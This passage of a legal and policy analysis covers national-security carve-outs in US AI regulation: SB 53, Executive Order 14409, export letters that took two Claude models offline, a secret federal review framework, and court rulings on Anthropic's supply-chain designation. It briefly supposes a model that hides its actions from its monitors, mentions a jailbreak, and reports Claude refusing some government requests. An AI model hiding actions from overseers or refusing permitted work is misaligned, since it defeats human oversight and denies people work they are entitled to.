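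If the customer were the Pentagon, the developer could redact information about the project more easily, and a secrecy term in the contract could exempt it from publishing a report at all. It would still have to report a critical safety incident unless the contract or federal law prevented it from doing so.

| | EU AI Act, German ministry | California, German ministry | California, Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
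| Shared base model | Model duties apply | Safety framework and summaries of internal risks | Same |
| Public chatbot | System duties apply | Transparency report and incident reports | Same |
| Modified version | Outside the system duties; model duties disputed | Transparency report if substantially modified; incident reports | Same, unless the contract strictly conflicts |

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which gives them another way to loosen the rules. A developer could write weaker safeguards for military customers into its framework and comply with the law by following them, without invoking any security clause. But it would have to publish the framework, and if it added the exception later, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. In either case, it could redact only what was necessary.

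The shared base model matters most if the military work reveals a danger. Suppose the developer's engineers discover, while retraining the model for the Pentagon, that it can hide its actions from the people monitoring it. If that ability comes from the base model, the chatbot has it too. The contract might stop the developer from explaining how it made the discovery. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not legally keep telling the public that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

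## Federal control of frontier models in the United States

California, New York and Illinois publish their safety rules and make exceptions for national security. Since June 2026, the federal government has instead treated the review of frontier models itself as a national security matter. It relies on classified tests, private letters to companies and a framework the public cannot read.

### Executive Order 14409

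President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities," such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model," and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

The second was a voluntary framework. Under the White House order, developers can ask whether a model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help officials choose those partners. A May draft proposed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

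The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot cite that section to require a license, but agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer could not sue just because officials had ignored the disclaimer.

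The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a possible benefit of early access, which is that agencies could find dangerous abilities before criminals do. It also identifies several gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model unusually good at helping to design a pathogen might not qualify if its hacking skills were ordinary.

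### The letter that took two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict access to frontier models without a licensing law. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

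The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, says the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about access to Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique the company reviewed found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It adds that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

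At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The government does not appear to have published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic played down a serious weakness or officials overreacted to a small one.

Commerce has often used such "is-informed" letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export license, but a license requirement for every foreign national in the world was new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that chipmakers have received the letters about sales to particular customers in China.

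Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that there was a factual basis for fearing such use, but it points out several problems:

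- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely.
- Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it lacks the power now.
- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to citizens of every country.

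No court ruled on these objections. Anthropic chose to negotiate. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government but dropped the case once it could use the models again. Without a ruling, the department could use the same legal theory against another model.

On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic added new safeguards, and on June 30 Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

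The episode probably left Fable 5 better protected against this technique. But the letter also affected people who make models safer. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and the institute's foreign staff would have needed a license to continue. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign engineers would also have needed one, even to fix the weakness that had alarmed the government.

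The US government had also helped test the safeguards before the launch, but this early cooperation did not protect Anthropic. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* reports that a bipartisan group of House members wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask for the legal basis for the controls. At the July hearing, Kessler said that is-informed letters do not need approval from the state, defense and energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that major policies now arrive in private letters to individual companies. When another member asked how the government would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau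 has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

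About 20 companies got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on June 26. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI agreed to the staggered release but, according to the broadcaster DW, objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default."

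The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on July 9. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official disagreed, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies."

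That correctly described the law. OpenAI would not have broken any licensing rule by releasing the model to everyone in June. But Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then, and OpenAI had good reason to think it could receive a similar letter if it refused. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

Whether the government issues a request or an order affects how easily customers who had to wait can challenge the delay. Legion had a government directive to challenge, but a company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and was not among the first 20 would have had to prove that officials, not OpenAI, had kept it off the list.

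### The framework completed in August

A White House official said the voluntary framework was ready by its August 1 deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The administration had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

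The public knows about the framework mainly through people briefed at those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. The government must store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them, and keep detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

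They also encouraged companies to submit versions that were nearly ready for release. Testing these versions makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but it does much less to address powerful models that a company uses internally for months and may never sell.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that it does not restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. There are practical reasons for the exemption. Officials cannot limit access to a file that thousands of people have already copied, and a review could slow down small developers that give their models away.

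An early review would be most valuable for open-weight models. Commerce could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers the company controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights and someone then finds a dangerous ability, nobody can withdraw the model.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four federal bodies on September 1. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials are choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without any legislation authorizing the process. The government soon produced 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they disclosed very little.

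The group then narrowed its request to the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement.

On October 30 the government said it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that the government had to provide:

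| Records withheld | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| The seven-page framework, dated July 31 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges for internal advice and presidential communications |
| A draft executive order from May, with discussion of legal authority | Privileges for internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

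The 28 messages identify trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. They continued for more than two months after GPT-5.6 became public, so government approval of customers was not a one-time emergency measure. The index also makes it harder to believe that the companies alone decide who gets access.

The government has fairly strong reasons for withholding the customer names. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would help spies, and companies have a commercial interest in keeping their customer lists private.

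The government's case for withholding the framework looks weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so if the whole framework was classified, everyone who saw it at the August meeting should have held a clearance. A White House official had also implied that parts of it were not classified. Alex Goryachev's blog quotes the official as saying of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. The privilege for internal advice mostly protects discussion before a decision, but the framework was a finished policy that officials had shown to outside companies. No court had ruled on the government's claims by early November.

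### Reasons for and against a secret review

Supporters of the administration's approach can point out that the government found a way to respond to a suspected weakness within hours, while Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI. Trusted partners can use a new model to repair their software before attackers get access to the model. At the July hearing, Kessler doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security."

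There is also a good case for keeping the benchmark itself classified. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on published questions, and attackers might learn from some questions which government systems are vulnerable.

Critics object to how much else is secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling." More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute points out that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are good or see who helped shape the framework.

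Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a large developer that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller company may not know whether its next model will qualify. A customer may not know why a competitor received a model first. Allied governments are also uncertain, because nobody has said publicly whether they can be trusted partners.

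In June, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its tests of leading models' capabilities, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

The critics have the better argument on the framework's basic rules. An attacker would learn little from the definition of a covered model, the timetable for a review, or how a developer can contest a decision. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing category of its public export rules to list the technical features that concern it. Every developer would then know when it needed a license.

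### Rules for the government's own AI

An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-21, sets rules for most civilian uses of AI by federal agencies. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep people in charge of important decisions. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence systems, weapons, military command networks and systems that hold classified information. It could therefore require an agency to test a model before using it to decide benefit claims, but not before using the same model in a classified system.

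Trump issued separate instructions for national security systems in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. The memorandum replaced a Biden administration memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum had banned some uses, such as removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

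The memorandum NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026) explain that this targets companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A waiver lets an agency keep working with such a company for up to a year, but it does not lift a safety requirement.

| | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | NSPM-11 |
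|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Most agency AI, but not national security systems | National security systems |
| What an official can waive | A safety practice for a particular use | The duty to end a company's contract |
| Who decides | The agency's chief AI officer, in writing | The defense secretary, the director of national intelligence or another agency head |
| Who learns of it | OMB within 30 days; the public gets a summary | Two White House advisers within 30 days |

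The last two rows for NSPM-11 come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* and a guide by the government technology supplier Carahsoft. The reporting rule does not include Congress or the public. A developer that refused to let its model choose targets without human approval could lose its contracts, and an agency that wanted to keep the model would need an exception that would be reported only to the White House.

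The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) emphasizes that systems must be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. The privacy group EPIC is unconvinced, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

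A more detailed policy for national security systems was due within 90 days and, according to Carahsoft, was supposed to align with the OMB rules. If it does, it could restore testing requirements and limits on waivers, but outsiders could not check this if the policy is classified.

Another memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, gives a "National Manager" power to issue emergency directives for the same systems. It concerns protection against hackers and does not fill the gap in AI safeguards.

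### Federal efforts to displace state laws

The administration's campaign against state AI laws began before its review of frontier models. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

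The order begins by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security," but it directs the task force to challenge state laws on ordinary legal grounds, such as interference with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. The federal government does not appear to have sued any state over a frontier safety law on national security grounds.

Congress or a valid federal regulation can override a state law, but a president cannot do so by executive order. A court can also strike down a state law that interferes with foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it undercut agreements the president had made with other countries. The federal government could argue that California's demands for safety information similarly obstruct its efforts to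 keep AI secrets from China.

Executive Order 14409 weakens that argument. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the order does not mention displacing state laws, although doing so had been a priority six months earlier. A state duty to publish a safety framework does not obviously conflict with a federal review that developers can decline, as the government has repeatedly said.

A federal secrecy agreement could override state disclosure law without a lawsuit. Suppose a developer joins the federal review and agrees not to reveal anything about the tests. CAISI then finds that the model can break into hospital networks, and the developer fixes most of the problem before release. California's SB 53 would normally require the developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but the agreement could prevent it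 from disclosing CAISI's tests.

The developer could claim SB 53's exemption for conflicting federal contracts, at least for the federal results. California officials cannot read the framework, so they don't know whether participants make such a promise. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a declaration supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

### More control with fewer witnesses

Federal officials now have more practical control over frontier developers than any state does. California can seek a civil penalty after a violation, but the Commerce Department took two products off the market worldwide in one evening, which probably put more pressure on a company than a penalty would.

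Yet developers have no general federal duty to test their models or report dangerous failures. The government can learn a lot from a developer that cooperates and can threaten one that doesn't, but it has not said publicly what a developer must do to avoid trouble. A future administration could stop the reviews without congressional approval, and because the results are secret, outsiders might not notice.

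Favoritism is also difficult to detect. When Commerce singled out Anthropic, the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Just Security notes that the dispute led to speculation about retaliation. There may have been a sound technical reason for treating Anthropic and OpenAI differently. Published thresholds would have let people compare the two cases and helped the government defend itself if it had applied them fairly.

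The public still learns something about these models because state laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new releases. These documents have become more important now that CAISI's reports have reportedly stopped. If Congress replaced the state laws with the August framework, federal officials might know as much as they do now, but everyone else would have to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

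## When courts will review a national security declaration

A national security declaration rarely stops a court from hearing a case, but judges examine some parts of the declaration much more closely than others. American judges are most willing to decide whether the law grants the power an official is using. They are less willing to check whether the official met the law's conditions, and they seldom examine whether the stated reason was the real one.

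Suppose the president waives a safety-testing law for one frontier developer, saying the tests would delay a weapons program. A judge can usually tell from the law's text whether it allows such a waiver. To find out whether the tests would cause a delay, the judge needs the Pentagon's schedules and has to decide whether to believe them. If a critic says the president was actually rewarding a political ally, the judge has to determine the president's motive.

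### The emergency tariffs

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives presidents broad economic powers in an emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act does not authorize any tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, which affirmed a lower court's decision against two sets of tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito.

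The Court did not have to decide whether trade deficits that had lasted for decades were an emergency. In 2025 a lower court, the Court of International Trade, had gone further and examined whether the drug tariffs "deal with" the declared threat, as IEEPA requires. It found that they did not, because taxing lawful imports only put pressure on other governments. The higher courts did not review that finding, because they decided the case on whether IEEPA gave the president the power to impose the tariffs.

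The ruling is a strong argument against the claim that a declaration alone can suspend an AI safety law. An emergency lets a president use the powers Congress has attached to it, and a court can check whether those include suspending safety tests. But the ruling does little to help challengers when a law contains an explicit waiver, like the security clause in the Endangered Species Act, because the power then exists and they have to argue about the conditions for using it or the motives behind its use.

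The first of the tariffs were also in force for about a year before the Court struck them down. A developer with an unlawful waiver could release several models in that time.

### Why judges defer

Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine base in the 1980s because the Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to a board that reviews federal employees' dismissals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could not second-guess the denial. The majority reasoned that clearance decisions require predicting a person's behavior, and that an outside board lacked the expertise to do this. It also held that the president's control over secrets comes partly from the Constitution.

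Government lawyers now cite *Egan* in disputes that have nothing to do with security clearances. It would be a good precedent for the government if California demanded that state inspectors be allowed to read a classified incident report, but it applies less well to a waiver of safety tests, which doesn't give anyone access to a secret. The opinion also says that courts are reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise," so Congress can tell them to review these decisions more closely.

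*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) concerned restrictions on travelers from eight countries, most of them Muslim-majority. The law let the president bar foreigners after finding that their entry would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States." Trump made that finding in a long proclamation describing a worldwide review of how well governments shared information about travelers. The Supreme Court accepted the finding by five votes to four and doubted that judges should examine how persuasive it was.

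The challengers also argued that the real motive was hostility to Muslims, and cited Trump's campaign promises as evidence. The majority considered the statements but upheld the policy because security concerns could reasonably explain it. Under that test, a policy with a plausible official reason can survive strong evidence of another motive. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought a reasonable observer would conclude that hostility had driven the policy.

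In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), all nine justices upheld a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government feared that China would use the app to collect data on its 170 million American users. The Court did not require proof that China had already done so, because it thought the government's prediction was reasonable. TikTok said lawmakers' real aim was to control what people saw, but the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of the concern about data collection alone.

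The TikTok decision gives presidents less support than it might seem to. The justices deferred to Congress, which had written the ban, and they relied only on public evidence, although the government had also filed classified material. A president who suspended a safety law without clear permission from Congress would be asking judges to prefer his prediction to its judgment in passing the law.

Judges occasionally reject an official's explanation as false. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the commerce secretary's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, appeared contrived. His department's records showed that he had wanted to add the question before he looked for a reason. But he had not claimed that national security was at stake.

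### The two designations of Anthropic

Within a month in 2026, two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic.

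On March 4, Anthropic received formal notices that the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The company challenged the designations in separate courts on March 9. Both statutes require a written finding that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available."

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
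|---|---|---|
| Date of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
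| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation in March. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) later decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favor.

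Lin found that Hegseth's order to military contractors went far beyond his power under section 3252, which covers purchases for certain sensitive computer systems. Just Security had likewise concluded that the statute does not let the secretary force companies to cut ties with a supplier. The Justice Department had already backed away from the order. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, lists the department's assurances to the court, including that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

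Lin then examined whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon relied entirely on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered a milder measure.

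Lin also rejected the stated reason. Michael wrote in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company, which implied that the military needed its product. On the morning of March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later worked with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

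Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another supplier.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that officials cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security. But Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. He is right that this is a serious problem for a commander, but the Pentagon had simpler ways to deal with it. According to an article in Lawfare, it could end its contracts with Anthropic, decline to renew them, or tell particular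 contractors not to use the company.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had signaled its caution in April, when it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

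On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. The restrictions Anthropic trains into its models had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The majority thought officials could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when they needed it.

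The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not in retaliation for supporting AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. There is a good case for that view, because the definition starts with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests hidden tampering, whereas Anthropic had put its limits in a contract that the Pentagon could read. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when the statute's legislative history suggests that Congress was worried about different threats.

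The possibility that a model will refuse an order is a good reason for an army to choose another supplier, but a less convincing reason to put the supplier in the same legal category as a saboteur. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in the case.

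On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

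The full court does not appear to have decided by late November whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that it will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal the California decision. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under section 4713 but cannot enforce the broader bans.

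### Why similar facts produced different results

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. One refers to an "adversary," a term that is hard to apply to an American company with a Top Secret facility clearance, while the statute before the D.C. Circuit refers to a "person." That statute also uses "manipulate," which is more neutral than the other's "subvert," so the court could find a risk without finding hostility.

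The two courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin had to treat the social media posts as official decisions. The posts imposed a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which were much harder to defend than a decision about what the Pentagon installs on its own systems. Another article in Lawfare found no apparent legal basis for the government-wide ban. A penalty that goes well beyond the claimed danger is evidence that officials had another purpose.

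The judges also disagreed about what Claude's refusals showed. In 2025 the model had declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, not the one for national security agencies, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit treated refusals of government requests as a warning about what Claude might do in future. The judges differed over the overseas operation too. Lin stressed that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon he had no objection, while the D.C. Circuit majority stressed the doubt that the dispute had left.

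The courts disagreed about how much officials have to prove. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its worry, which is closer to the approach in *Egan*. Differences in the statutes and the scope of the bans don't fully explain why the courts split over the First Amendment, since the same Constitution applied in both cases.

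Anthropic had unusually good evidence of motive because officials announced the decision in angry posts and then emailed the company about a deal. A waiver that benefited a developer would probably come with a short, polite memorandum, and the developer would have no reason to publish its emails with the officials who granted it.

### Tests in Europe and at the World Trade Organization

In the European Union (EU), by contrast, a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The EU's Court of Justice said so in *Privacy International* (2020), in which a British campaign group challenged a system under which telephone and internet companies handed customers' data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. Britain argued that EU law did not apply, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The court held that it did apply, because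 the government had imposed duties on private companies. Member states later worded the AI Act's security exclusion to get around this ruling.

On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the court considered French and Belgian laws that made companies store everyone's communications data. It allowed governments to order this only when their country faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable." The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to check that the threat exists and issue a binding decision. American judges usually avoid reviewing whether such a threat exists, but the European test requires that this review be available.

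The test can still favor governments. When the French case returned to France's highest administrative court in 2021, the court agreed that terrorism and other threats justified storing data. But it required the government to reassess the threat periodically, so officials at least have to justify the order again.

One World Trade Organization (WTO) clause looks self-judging because it lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests during a war or "other emergency in international relations." In *Russia—Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Central Asia. Russia said that only it could judge its security needs, and the United States agreed that a panel could not review such a claim.

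The panel disagreed. It held that the words "which it considers" let a country judge what is necessary, but that whether an emergency exists is a fact the panel could check. It found that the conflict between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 was an emergency. The country must also act in good faith, which means stating its security interests clearly enough and taking measures that could plausibly protect them. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the country has to state those interests. The panel found that Russia had met this standard and ruled in its favor.

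Saudi Arabia did not fully meet the test the following year. During a break in relations with Qatar, it had failed to prosecute a service that pirated a Qatari broadcaster's programs. A panel accepted that there was an emergency, but could not see how letting commercial pirates go unpunished protected Saudi security.

The same reasoning would work well for AI. Suppose a government at war exempted a developer from safety tests on all its products. A court could accept that the war was real and that officials were the best judges of what the army needed, and still ask how skipping the tests on a children's homework app would help the army. The judges would not need secret information to ask this, and an official with a good answer could give it briefly.

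However, WTO panels have little power over a country that ignores them. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security justification for steel and aluminum tariffs, and the United States refused to accept the result. Only governments can bring these cases, so a person harmed by a waiver could not bring one.

### Who could challenge a waiver that helps a developer

Anthropic sued because the government had harmed it. A developer that receives a waiver has no such reason to sue, and the officials who granted the waiver won't challenge it. A court will therefore review the waiver only if someone else with standing sues. In American federal courts, the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the waiver caused and that a court could remedy.

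People who fear an AI accident will find it difficult to show that they have standing to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would intercept their calls. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue, since they could not show that interception was "certainly impending." Someone worried about an untested AI model would have the same problem, and would share the risk with millions of others. The groups suing over the Clean Air Act exemptions have an easier task because their members can point to a particular plant nearby.

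After an accident, an injured person clearly has standing to sue the developer. If the developer cited the waiver as a defense, the plaintiff could argue that the waiver was invalid. But a ruling at that point would not undo the injury, and a developer with immunity under section 707 of the Defense Production Act would keep that immunity even if the court found the waiver invalid.

A waiver of a duty to publish may be easier to challenge in court. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue over information about campaign spending that they said the law required an organization to disclose. By the same logic, if a law entitled the public to read a model's safety report, a researcher who needed the report might have standing to sue before any accident happened. The Court has since suggested that plaintiffs must also show some harm from not having the information.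 The researcher would not have this claim if the developer owed the report only to a government agency.

States have a stronger case for standing to sue if a federal waiver displaces their own laws. If California lost the power to enforce its reporting rules against a developer, it could point to that loss as its injury. Its case would be weaker if the waiver lifted only a federal duty. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not challenge federal policy on whom to arrest for immigration violations, even though they said the policy cost them money. California might have a stronger case if it had accepted the federal reports in place of those required by its own rules and then stopped receiving them.

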